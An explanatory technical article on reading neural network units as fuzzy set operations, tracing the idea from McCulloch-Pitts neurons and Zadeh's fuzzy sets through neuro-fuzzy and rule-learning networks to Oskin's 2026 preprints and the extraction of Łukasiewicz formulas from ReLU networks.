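# Fuzzy set operations as a way of interpreting neural network units

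## Fuzzy set operations and the hidden units they describe

A hidden unit in a neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns a single number. Suppose a unit in a language model returns a value near 1 when the current text is a quotation but not a heading, near 0 when it is a heading or not a quotation, and in between when the case is doubtful. A reader could describe this unit as the fuzzy set operation "A but not B", where A is the set of quotations and B is the set of headings. Oskin (2026) uses this example in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* to motivate a language model in which many units have exactly that form.

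Researchers can arrive at such a description in two ways. They can attach logic to a finished network, either by translating its arithmetic or by labelling what its units respond to, or they can design the units to compute set operations from the start. Much of the recent evidence on the second approach comes from one computer scientist, Mark Oskin of the University of Washington, who posted four preprints on it between June and September 2026. For these preprints, Oskin trained small language models with about 125 million adjustable numbers (parameters) each.

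### Degrees of membership

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced fuzzy sets to describe classes without a sharp boundary, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. A fuzzy set assigns each object a membership, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the object belongs, whereas an ordinary set either contains an object or does not. For the numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a membership of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. Zadeh granted that these values are subjective, but the theory fixes how to combine them.

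If an object has membership a in a fuzzy set A and b in a fuzzy set B, its membership in Zadeh's complement, "not A", is 1 − a. Its membership in the intersection, "A and B", is the smaller of a and b, and its membership in the union, "A or B", is the larger. One reason for these choices is that they make the intersection the largest fuzzy set contained in both A and B, and the union the smallest that contains both. Set difference, "A but not B", is the intersection of A with the complement of B. If every membership is exactly 0 or 1, these operations reduce to those of ordinary set theory.

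### Three families of operations

There are other reasonable ways to compute "and" besides taking the smaller number. Zadeh's paper included the product ab as an alternative, and later work settled on a general standard, the t-norm (short for triangular norm). A t-norm is any function T that turns two memberships into one and meets four conditions: the order of the inputs does not matter; their grouping does not matter; raising an input never lowers the result; and T(1, a) = a, so combining a membership with a wholly true condition leaves it unchanged. Each t-norm also defines a matching "or". Because "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)", the union is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b).

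*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists six t-norms. Three of them, the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, recur across research on neural networks. All three appear in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), a framework for training networks against logical formulas, and in *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2021). The table gives their values for an item with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, such as a line of text that is fairly clearly a quotation and only slightly like a heading.

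| | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | min(a, b) = 0.3 | ab = 0.24 | max(a + b − 1, 0) = 0.1 |
| A or B | max(a, b) = 0.8 | a + b − ab = 0.86 | min(a + b, 1) = 1 |
| A but not B | min(a, 1 − b) = 0.7 | a(1 − b) = 0.56 | max(a − b, 0) = 0.5 |
| A and not A | min(a, 1 − a) = 0.2 | a(1 − a) = 0.16 | 0 |
| A and A | a = 0.8 | a² = 0.64 | max(2a − 1, 0) = 0.6 |

The same two memberships give an intersection three times as large under the minimum as under the Łukasiewicz rule. The minimum depends only on the weaker condition, so raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 changes nothing. The product scales each membership down by the other. The Łukasiewicz rule adds up how far each condition falls short of 1 (here 0.2 and 0.7) and subtracts the total from 1, which makes it the strictest of the three. Two conditions that are each half true yield 0.5 under the minimum, 0.25 under the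 product and 0 under Łukasiewicz.

The fourth row tends to surprise people who know ordinary logic, where "A and not A" is always false. A man on the borderline of tallness is tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, so the minimum makes him "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5 as well. The Łukasiewicz family keeps the contradiction at 0, but it can give "A and A" a lower value than A, as the last row shows. Only the minimum always leaves "A and A" equal to A. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, trace known misunderstandings of fuzzy logic to the fact that formulas equivalent in classical logic need not be equivalent in fuzzy logic. Using classical rules to simplify formulas read off a network can therefore change their values.

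Oskin's units use the product. One advantage of the product is that the part of A inside B (0.24) and the part outside B (0.56) add up to A's value of 0.8. The parts sum to 1.0 with the minimum and 0.6 with Łukasiewicz. "A but not B" could also be defined as A minus the intersection. This definition still gives 0.56 with the product, but it gives 0.5 with the minimum and 0.7 with Łukasiewicz, the reverse of their values in the table.

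The graded "not" is a separate choice. *Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (2026) describes a formal system called product logic, in which "not x" equals 1 when x is exactly 0 and equals 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the slight resemblance to a heading, b = 0.3, would reduce "A but not B" to 0. The rule would also be nearly useless in a network that learns by small adjustments, since for any b above 0 a slight change in b would not change the output. The complement 1 − b changes whenever b does, and van Krieken and colleagues also use it throughout.

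The choice of family matters less when memberships are more extreme. For a = 0.98 and b = 0.02, the difference is 0.98, 0.96 or 0.96, depending on the family, so the same name fits in each case. Units whose values lie mostly near 0 or 1 are called crisp, and for them "A but not B" means much the same thing whichever formula computes it, but for values in the middle of the range the meaning depends on the formula.

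A fuzzy quantifier extends these operations from two memberships to many. "All" applies a family's "and" along the whole list, and "some" applies its "or". No t-norm gives "most", but the average membership is a simple substitute. For memberships of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, "all" is 0.3 under the minimum, 0.14 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz. "Some" is 0.8, 0.94 and 1 in the same three families, and the average is 0.57. The families differ more on long lists. Twenty items with a membership of 0.9 each satisfy "all" to degree 0.9, 0.12 and 0, respectively. In a language model the list can be the tokens so far, and Oskin later uses this to give units a graded version of "some recent token had A".

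### Membership is not probability

Hájek and colleagues distinguish degrees of membership from probabilities. A membership of 0.8 is the degree to which a vague statement is true, while probability measures belief in statements that are either true or false. For example, a man can be tall to degree 0.8 even when his height is known to the millimetre, so the 0.8 does not express uncertainty about his height.

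Fuzzy logic also combines numbers differently from probability. If one statement has probability 0.8 and another has probability 0.3, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how the statements are related, and is 0.24 only if they are independent. In fuzzy logic, once someone has picked a t-norm, the answer depends only on 0.8 and 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry makes the same distinction. The three intersections in the table match the highest possible probability, the probability under independence and the lowest possible probability, which makes the two subjects easier to confuse. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds that memberships, unlike the probabilities of a set of rival states, don't have to sum to 1. A line of text can therefore be a quotation to degree 0.8 and a joke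 to degree 0.9.

Work on neural networks blurs the distinction between membership and probability. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), another of Oskin's preprints, treats a unit's value as a soft answer to whether some feature is present at a token, and describes intermediate values as a partial or uncertain degree. Partial presence is membership, whereas uncertainty about presence is closer to probability. The arithmetic of a trained unit does not determine which of these a value of 0.6 represents, so anyone who reads it as membership has to defend that interpretation.

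### What a hidden unit computes

An ordinary hidden unit works in two steps. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias. It then passes this sum through a fixed curve, the activation function φ:

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

Training sets the weights and the bias, and the designer picks the curve. ReLU, a common choice, returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU and is the ordinary unit in Oskin's comparisons. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any sum z to a number between 0 and 1. For a sum of 1, the three return 1, 0.84 and 0.73; for a sum of −1, they return 0, −0.16 and 0.27.

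Of these, only the sigmoid's output can serve as a membership without further work. A GELU unit may return 5, or a little less than 0, and then "not B" has no obvious value. Oskin gives this as the reason for bounding values before combining them. A set-operation unit in the June preprint computes two weighted sums from the same input and applies a sigmoid to each, which gives two memberships, the operands A and B. If the sums are 1.39 and −0.85, the operands are 0.8 and 0.3, and the outputs are A·B = 0.24 and A·(1 − B) = 0.56. Oskin calls a layer with such units a negation-capable feed-forward network, or NC-FFN, and adds that "capable" describes the architecture and is not a claim about performance. A conventional unit can also compute a fuzzy set operation, since the Łukasiewicz difference max(a − b, 0) is a ReLU applied to a weighted sum of two memberships.

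### Feed-forward layers and attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes the hidden units of a model with twelve layers, 768 numbers per token and 3,072 units in each feed-forward layer, or nearly 37,000 units in all. The model has no bias terms, so each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a GELU. A unit's read row is the list of its 768 incoming weights, which determine what activates it. Its write column is a second list of 768 numbers. The layer multiplies this column by the unit's activation and adds the result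 to the token's vector, where later layers can use it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

A name like "A but not B" describes only what a unit reads. The unit's effect on the prediction depends on its write column, which Oskin's designs leave unconstrained. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) therefore separates detection, the condition a unit responds to, from naming, whether the unit's output corresponds to any recognizable word or category. A unit could detect a condition cleanly and still write a vector that nobody can put into words.

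At each position, an attention head gives the tokens so far weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. If those values are memberships, the average is also a membership, giving the degree to which a feature was present among the positions the head attended to. A feed-forward unit's set operation combines only what is present at one token, so information about earlier tokens has to reach it through attention or a separate mechanism, such as a quantifier over the sequence. For example, a unit for "this token is a verb and its subject is plural" receives only the verb's vector, so it can work only if attention has already copied the subject's number there.

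### Why units are hard to read

Many units are hard to name because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation, which Oskin takes from Elhage and colleagues (2022), is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the vector space and letting these directions overlap a little.

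A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network might fit in three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A ReLU unit that reads the direction (−1, 0) then returns 0.5 when either the second or the third feature is present alone, although the two may be unrelated. If the features rarely occur together, the network loses little by this arrangement, but the unit becomes much harder to name. A space with 768 dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps become smaller and far more numerous.

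Logical units do not remove this difficulty. In A·(1 − B), we know exactly how the operands combine, but A is still a weighted sum over a vector that encodes many features, so it may respond to commas, dates and German surnames alike. Oskin acknowledges in the June preprint that the design does not generally ensure that each operand has a single meaning.

### Three claims in one name

The claim that a unit computes "A but not B" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the unit's formula has this form, its behaviour matches this description, or the model relies on it for this purpose.

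The claim about form is the easiest to establish. Oskin's set-operation units satisfy it by design, before any training, and one can check this by reading the code.

Whether a unit behaves as its logical formula suggests has to be tested empirically. If B is 0.5 for every input, A·B and A·(1 − B) both equal half of A, and the unit simply detects A. Oskin suspects this of most units above the first layer of the NC-FFN model, where the average value of B is close to 0.5. The average alone cannot establish this, because a B that varies evenly between 0 and 1 has the same average. Even when a unit does compute a logical operation, its description can name the wrong one. In the clearest readable unit in the June preprint, A responds to frequent function tokens such as commas and "the". The A·B output keeps the function tokens, and the A·(1 − B) output picks out content tokens such as "Antonio"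 and "Nintendo". Oskin describes the unit as "frequent token AND NOT content word", which has the form of a set difference, A·(1 − B), but the tokens it describes are the ones that the intersection, A·B, keeps.

Ablation tests whether a model relies on a unit by removing the unit and measuring how much the predictions worsen. Removing the output of this function-word unit changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (the usual measure of that error), a negligible amount. However, removing the distinction between function and content words from the layer's whole output worsened predictions far more than removing a random direction did. These results suggest that the model uses the distinction, but that many units carry it and no single one is needed.

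A unit can also have a meaningful role without a set operation in its formula. For example, a GELU unit might respond to quotations that are not headings, and the model might depend on it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin says that any name for a unit should be coherent, meaning that the tokens that drive the unit have something in common and so do the tokens it promotes. The name should also be verified against the model's behaviour, since a sensible-looking list of tokens proves little. A logical formula does not guarantee that a unit's name will meet either requirement.

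### Measuring the whole model

Three measures show whether a model with readable units still works as a language model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 19 tokens. BLiMP has 67 subtasks made up of pairs of sentences that differ on a point of grammar, and it measures how often the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5. LAMBADA measures how often the model predicts the last word of a passage when that word depends on the wider context.

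Small differences on these measures can come from random variation between training runs. Oskin trained the same GELU model eight times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Three runs went wrong and ended at perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The other five ranged from 19.00 to 19.65 in perplexity and from 0.248 to 0.274 on LAMBADA. The June preprint's language models with set-operation units had one run per configuration, so a gap of 0.1 in perplexity or 0.01 on LAMBADA between one of them and the GELU baseline could easily come from the random seed. Oskin judged the eight runs only on perplexity and LAMBADA, so the noise in BLiMP scores is unknown.

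## How neural units came to be given logical roles

The idea that a neural unit might compute "A but not B" is as old as the mathematical study of neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated each neuron as a proposition that is true whenever the neuron fires. Researchers have since variously defined a unit as an "and", an "or" or a "not" by its threshold, its formula, its place in a rule, or a setting learned in training.

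### Thresholds and sieves

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that neurons are all-or-none and that a signal takes one time step to pass from one neuron to the next. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory connections are active to reach its threshold, but a single active inhibitory connection prevents it from firing. Suppose a neuron has one excitatory connection from A and one from B. With a threshold of 1 it computes "A or B", and with a threshold of 2 it computes "A and B". If the connection from B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the neuron computes "A but not B". McCulloch and Pitts showed that these three operations and a delay are enough to describe every network without loops.

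The list does not include a plain "not B", because a neuron representing it would have to fire with nothing exciting it. In a network without loops, no neuron can represent a statement that is true when none of the inputs fire. Negation therefore occurs only within a set difference, as in "A and not B".

Their worked example is a sensory illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays there. In their network, one neuron fires if the cold receptor was active two steps ago but not one step ago, and it triggers the sensation of heat. Another neuron fires if the receptor was active at both steps, and it produces the sensation of cold. The formula also implies that a long cold touch should end with a flash of heat, since at that moment the receptor has been active and has just stopped.

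McCulloch and Pitts worked out this wiring by hand and noted that indefinitely many different networks realize any given formula. A formula that matches a network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine how the network is wired.

Fuzzy sets made it possible to give such units graded values. Zadeh illustrated his 1965 operations with a network of sieves, in which the size of each sieve's mesh is an item's membership in one set. Two sieves in series let through only what fits the finer mesh, so they act as an "and". Two sieves side by side let through whatever fits the coarser mesh, so they act as an "or". An arrangement for "((A or B) and C) or D" acts like a single sieve. However, a person has to choose the arrangement, and the sieve network does not learn.

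### AND and OR neurons

A unit that learns from data usually has many inputs, most of them irrelevant to its job. An "and" of a hundred memberships is close to 0 for almost every item, so the unit needs some way to ignore most of its inputs. In the early 1990s, the engineer Witold Pedrycz and others solved this by giving each input a weight between 0 and 1 and combining the weight with the input by a fuzzy operation. Pedrycz (1994), in *Neural Networks*, describes the resulting AND and OR neurons, and Pedrycz and Gomide (2007), in *From Logic Expressions to Logic Networks*, give their formulas. If the product serves as "and", these are:

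OR neuron: y = 1 − (1 − w₁x₁)(1 − w₂x₂)…(1 − wₙxₙ)

AND neuron: y = (x₁ + w₁ − w₁x₁)(x₂ + w₂ − w₂x₂)…(xₙ + wₙ − wₙxₙ)

The OR neuron takes "x and w" for each input x and its weight w, then the "or" of the results. A weight of 0 turns an input into 0, which has no effect on an "or". The AND neuron takes "x or w" for each input, then the "and" of the results, so a weight of 1 turns an input into 1, which has no effect on an "and". For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, an AND neuron with both weights at 0 returns the full intersection, 0.24. Raising the second weight to 0.5 turns 0.3 into 0.65 and raises the output to 0.52. At a weight of 1, the second input no longer affects the output, which is 0.8.

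Pedrycz represented negation by feeding the neuron the complement 1 − x of any input x that should inhibit it. "A but not B" is then an AND neuron that takes A and 1 − B as inputs and masks all others. Pedrycz also warned against extending the scale to −1 to 1, because the t-norm rules then fail. If AND is the product, for instance, "false and false" would be (−1)(−1) = 1, or true.

A layer of AND neurons followed by an OR neuron yields a list of rules. Pedrycz and Gomide translate one small network as "if x₂ or (x₂ and x₁), then y", with a number attached to each part. The first rule has the larger weight in the OR neuron, 0.9. Its AND neuron masks x₁ completely and, with a weight of 0.7, masks most of x₂. With the product family, the network therefore outputs 0.63 even when both inputs are 0, and only 0.94 when both are 1. Someone who read the rule without its numbers would expect y to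 be false whenever x₂ is false.

Pedrycz also built a compound unit in which an OR neuron combines the outputs of an AND neuron and another OR neuron. Two further weights set the balance between those two outputs. The unit is a pure "and" at one extreme and a pure "or" at the other, so training can determine which it becomes.

### Units as conditions of rules

Neuro-fuzzy systems give a unit a logical role by having it represent the condition of an if-then rule. The best known is ANFIS, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which Jyh-Shing Roger Jang developed in the early 1990s. *A parameterized activation function for learning fuzzy logic operations* (Godfrey and Gashler, 2017) describes the five layers that such systems generally have. The first layer takes in measurements, the second converts them into memberships, and the third multiplies memberships to find how far each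 rule's condition holds. The fourth rescales these strengths, and the fifth adds up the rules' contributions.

Consider a fan controller with two rules: "if the room is warm and the air is humid, run the fan at 80%" and "if the room is cool and the air is dry, run it at 10%". Suppose the room is warm to degree 0.7 and cool to degree 0.3, and the air is humid to degree 0.6 and dry to degree 0.4. The rule units return 0.42 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total gives 0.78 and 0.22, and the weighted average of the two recommendations is a fan speed of about 64%. (In ANFIS a recommendation can also be a linear function of the measurements.)

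The rule unit is a fuzzy "and". Godfrey and Gashler call the final sum an "or", but that name doesn't fit well here because raising an input to an "or" never lowers its output. In this network, the fan would slow down if the "cool and dry" condition became truer.

Training in these systems adjusts the curves that define "warm" and "humid" as well as the weights in the output layer, so a unit's name can become inaccurate. If training moves the centre of "warm" from 25 to 12 degrees, the unit still computes an "and" of two memberships, but one of them no longer matches the word "warm".

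### Units that learn their operation

In a standard neuro-fuzzy system the designer decides in advance that the rules are "ands". Godfrey and Gashler wanted a unit that could discover its operation by gradient descent, the usual method of training networks by small adjustments. They represent true as 1 and false as −1, and give each unit one adjustable number, α:

output = (x + α)(y + α) / (|α| + 1) − |α|

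At α = 1 the formula is "and", at α = −1 it is "nor" (neither input is true), and at α = 0 it is xy, which is true when the inputs agree. Negating these gives "nand", "or" and "exclusive or" respectively. But the formula treats x and y alike, so no value of α makes it "A but not B". The network needs two layers for that, one to negate B and another to combine the result with A.

When α falls between whole numbers, the unit's operation has no ordinary name. At α = 0.5, for example, the unit behaves like "and" except when both inputs are false, where it returns −0.33. In that case "and" would return −1 and "the inputs agree" would return 1. Godfrey and Gashler acknowledge that their function is not a t-norm, as Pedrycz's warning about the −1 to 1 scale would suggest.

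To get readable formulas, they rounded every α and every connection weight to the nearest whole number. On a breast cancer dataset, the score for one class became "(input 0 or input 3) + (input 1 or input 5)", and rounding the whole network raised the error only from 2.77% to 2.84%. On a dataset of waveforms with three classes, rounding raised the error from 15% to 68%, about as bad as guessing. The waveform formulas clearly do not describe what that network computed, though the operation names are not the only cause, because the rounded formulas also leave out a smoothing step between layers.

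*Fuzzy Logic Interpretation of Quadratic Networks* (Fan and Wang, 2018) uses a quadratic neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and adds a weighted sum of the squared inputs before applying the activation function. A single quadratic neuron can compute "exclusive or", for example as (a − b)². An ordinary unit can't, because its boundary between true and false is a straight line. A quadratic neuron can also compute A(1 − B) directly, since A and 1 − B can each be written as a weighted sum plus a constant.

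Fan and Wang count every quadratic function as a generalized fuzzy operation, including some that match no conventional logic gate. They sort the neurons by the signs of the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the squared and product terms. These signs show how many directions the function curves upward in and how many it curves downward in. The resulting classes have little to do with logic in the ordinary sense. For example, "A and B" is ab, and "A but not B" is a − ab. Both have one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so they fall into the same class even though they pick out opposite parts of A.

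Differentiable logic-gate networks restrict the choice to named operations. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Felix Petersen and colleagues gave each unit two inputs, chosen at random before training and then fixed. Two inputs allow 16 possible logic gates, including "and", "or" and "A but not B". During training, the unit outputs a weighted average of graded versions of all 16, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, graded "and" gives 0.24 and graded "A but not B" gives 0.56, so a unit with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on these gates would output 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.56, or about 0.34. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. That gate's name describes the unit's operation exactly, but a deep unit's inputs come from other, randomly connected gates and may mean nothing to a reader.

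### Logic from an ordinary unit

In *Interpretable neural networks based on continuous-valued logic and multicriteria decision operators*, Csiszár, Csiszár and Dombi (2019) returned to the weighted sum and showed how its constants determine which logical operation a unit performs. Their unit adds up the weighted inputs and a constant, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the settings for several operations, with results for a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. The row for "A but not B" follows from the same scheme, as the complement of "if A, then B".

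| Operation | Weight of a | Weight of b | Constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| If A, then B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A but not B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |

In the Łukasiewicz operations, "and" and "or" differ only in a constant, much as they differed only in the threshold for McCulloch and Pitts. Csiszár and colleagues chose the operations before training, so the network learned only the first layer, where each unit measures the degree to which an input satisfies an inequality. They left learning the operations to future work.

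The only "and" an ordinary unit can compute is the Łukasiewicz "and". Alvarez, Urenda and colleagues prove this in *Towards Fast and Understandable Computations*. "A and B" must equal "B and A", so the two weights must be equal and the output can depend only on the sum a + b. If a is 0, the output must be 0 for every b, so it is 0 for all sums up to 1. If a is 1, the output must equal b, so for sums between 1 and 2 it is the sum minus 1. Together these give max(a + b − 1, 0). A designer who prefers the product has to add a multiplication, as Oskin does, or another layer.

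### Formulas that people supply

In some well-known systems that combine logic with neural networks, people write the formulas. In Logic Tensor Networks, for example, a user might write "every cat is an animal". Ordinary networks estimate the degree to which each object is a cat and the degree to which it is an animal. Fuzzy operations use these estimates to compute how true the sentence is, and training adjusts the networks to make it truer. The logic connects the networks' outputs, and their hidden units have no assigned logical operation.

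In 2020, Riegel and colleagues introduced Logical Neural Networks, which build a logical formula into the architecture. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues explain in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) that these networks encode a template for a logical rule and then learn the best rule of that form from a database. A unit's role is clear because somebody wrote the template.

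A role that people assign to a unit may not survive training, however. Perreault and colleagues recount that Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks (1994) successfully encoded expert rules in conventional units and then refined them on data. Nobody could extract the rules afterwards, because training had spread the knowledge across many units. Extracting rules from conventional networks therefore became a separate problem.

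Researchers working on knowledge graphs applied predefined formulas to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent things. A knowledge graph stores facts such as "Japan hosted the Olympics", and a query might ask which countries have hosted the Olympics but are not in Europe. BetaE, which Hongyu Ren and Jure Leskovec published in 2020, represents a query as a set of probability distributions. It negates a query by replacing each distribution's two parameters with their reciprocals, which turns regions of high density into regions of low density.

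FuzzQE, the system in *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, uses 1 − b instead. It represents a query as a list of numbers from 0 to 1 and negates it by subtracting each number from 1. With the product as "and", it answers the Olympics query by computing a(1 − b) at every position in the list, where a comes from "hosted the Olympics" and b from "in Europe". Oskin's set-difference units use the same arithmetic, but in FuzzQE the user's query determines where it is applied. The individual positions in FuzzQE's list also have no names, and only the whole list stands for "in Europe".

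### Recent rule networks

Current rule-learning networks use units much like Pedrycz's neurons. Perreault and colleagues let each weight run from −1 to 1. A weight of 1 means the rule requires the input, 0 means the input has no effect, and −1 means the rule requires the input's absence. For a positive weight v, an AND unit uses the factor 1 − v(1 − x), which is Pedrycz's formula with w = 1 − v. For a negative weight of size v, the factor is 1 − vx. One unit can thus learn "A but not B" without a separate input for "not B".

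Each AND unit also has a bias, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that accounts for conditions missing from the data. If the network must recognize green balls but receives no colour information, the bias can represent the share of balls that are green. Perreault and colleagues interpret all these values as probabilities, so the multiplication is strictly correct only if several independence assumptions hold. They concede that one of these assumptions is false in most cases. When every input and weight is 0, 1 or −1 and the biases have no effect, the formulas reduce to ordinary logic and the assumptions are unnecessary.

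Their classifier passes measurements such as blood pressure through sigmoids that act as soft cut-offs, then through a layer of AND units, which allow negation, and finally through an OR unit for each class. After training, a search replaces each weight with 0, 1 or −1, depending on how the choice affects the error. In one of their examples, an AND unit has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy", and rounding turns it into "ball that is not green". The original unit gives a light green ball a value of 0.30 (if its bias is 1), while the rounded unit gives it 0.

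The network was tested on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where it had to predict whether × had won. It recovered exactly the eight rules a person would write down, one for three × marks in each row, column and diagonal. In a preliminary run, another network with perfect accuracy found the row and column rules but learned a different rule for the diagonals, that × wins if a diagonal contains no ○. The two diagonal rules are equivalent on finished boards, but under the second an empty board would count as a win for ×.

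Four rules identified every case of chronic kidney disease in records from 400 patients. One requires albumin in the urine, haemoglobin below 14.9 and a packed cell volume below 48.3. Another is "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease". That held for these patients, but many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. The researchers selected the rules using the same 400 records and present them as suggestions for experts to investigate.

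Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, stack several layers of such units, alternating "and" with "or", to predict which articles readers will click. A negative weight again means "not". When they changed the weights so that none could be negative, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a clicked article above an unclicked one) fell from 0.69 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the typical starting weight, which the change also moved from about 0 to about 0.5, because an "and" of many half-weighted inputs starts out close to 0.

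Innerebner and colleagues interpret the model by dropping all connections with weights below a threshold and treating the rest as ordinary logic. For the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, this yields six rules, all of which an article should satisfy. The rule with the largest weight requires the article to be in the "page 9" category or no more than a day old. Two others are identical and exclude articles between 30 minutes and an hour old. The remaining three are always true, because each contains "not between 30 minutes and an hour old, or not more than a day old", and no article can be both ages.

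One of these three also includes the "nation" category and low view counts, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model uses them. The extracted rule cannot support this, because its value never changes. The graded unit behind it can still vary, because its weights are below 1. Any evidence that the model uses those features therefore has to come from the weights that the extraction discards.

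## Translating a trained network into fuzzy formulas

Rounding a trained network's weights, as Perreault and colleagues did, produces short rules that may disagree with the network. Some networks can instead be translated exactly, into a formula whose value equals the network's output for every input. This is possible for ReLU networks because the Łukasiewicz operations, like ReLU units, consist of sums and cut-offs.

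The clipped units of Csiszár and colleagues, which limit a weighted sum to between 0 and 1, can compute all three operations. A plain ReLU can compute "A and B", max(0, a + b − 1), and "A but not B", max(0, a − b). "A or B", min(1, a + b), also needs the upper limit. Two layers of ReLU arithmetic can compute it, since min(1, t) = 1 − max(0, 1 − t).

A whole network translates by substitution. Take a network with inputs a and b, two hidden units and an output that adds them up:

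h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

The hidden units compute "A but not B" and "B but not A". At most one of them is above 0, so their sum never exceeds 1 and equals their "or". The network's formula is therefore "(A but not B) or (B but not A)", the exclusive "or" that no single ordinary unit can compute. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the hidden units return 0.5 and 0, and the network and the formula both give 0.5.

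### McNaughton's theorem

In 1951, the logician Robert McNaughton proved that a function whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1 has a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. The exclusive "or" above has two such pieces, a − b and b − a.

The integer requirement comes from the operations, which only add, subtract and limit results to the range 0 to 1. A Łukasiewicz formula always returns 0 or 1 when its inputs are all 0 or 1, so no formula can compute half of a, which is 0.5 when a is 1. The product ab has no formula either, because its graph is curved.

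This rules out an exact Łukasiewicz translation of Oskin's language models, because GELU and the sigmoid are curved and the set-operation units multiply their operands.

In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) prove that every ReLU network with integer weights and biases, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, can be written as a Łukasiewicz formula, and that every Łukasiewicz formula can be written as such a network. They also give an algorithm for extracting the formula from a network.

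### The extraction algorithm

One example network has a single input x, hidden units h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), and output max(0, h₁ − 2h₂). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

The algorithm first replaces every ReLU with clipped units. Because the inputs are bounded, it can compute the largest sum each unit can receive. For the first hidden unit this is 2, so max(0, 2x) becomes clip(2x) + clip(2x − 1). At x = 0.8, these are 1 and 0.6, which add up to the original 1.6. The other hidden unit never exceeds 1, so a single clipped unit, clip(2x − 1), can replace it. The output then receives clip(2x) + clip(2x − 1) − 2·clip(2x − 1), which simplifies to clip(2x) − clip(2x − 1).

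Next, the algorithm translates each clipped unit by removing one input at a time. If g is what remains of the unit's sum after taking away x, then

clip(g + x) = (clip(g) or x) and clip(g + 1)

When g is between 0 and 1, clip(g + 1) is 1 and has no effect, which leaves "g or x", which equals min(1, g + x). When g is between −1 and 0, clip(g) is 0, which leaves "x and (g + 1)", which equals max(0, g + x). Both results match the unit's output. A negative weight becomes a "not", since clip(f) = 1 − clip(1 − f).

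The identity turns the hidden unit clip(2x) into "x or x" and the hidden unit clip(2x − 1) into "x and x". The output unit subtracts the second hidden unit from the first, so it is "h₁ but not h₂". In a larger example, Zhang and Bölcskei turn clip(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) into "x₁ and (x₃ but not x₂)".

Finally, the algorithm substitutes the hidden units' formulas into the output's formula, which gives "(x or x) but not (x and x)". In classical logic this is a contradiction, because "x or x" and "x and x" both reduce to x, so simplifying it by the classical rules would wrongly imply that the network always outputs 0. With the fuzzy operations used here, the formula has the value 1 at x = 0.5 and measures how close x is to half true.

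### Fractional weights and large activations

Trained networks rarely have integer weights, so Zhang and Bölcskei extend the method to two richer logics. One adds division by whole numbers to handle rational weights, and the other adds multiplication by any constant from 0 to 1 to handle real weights.

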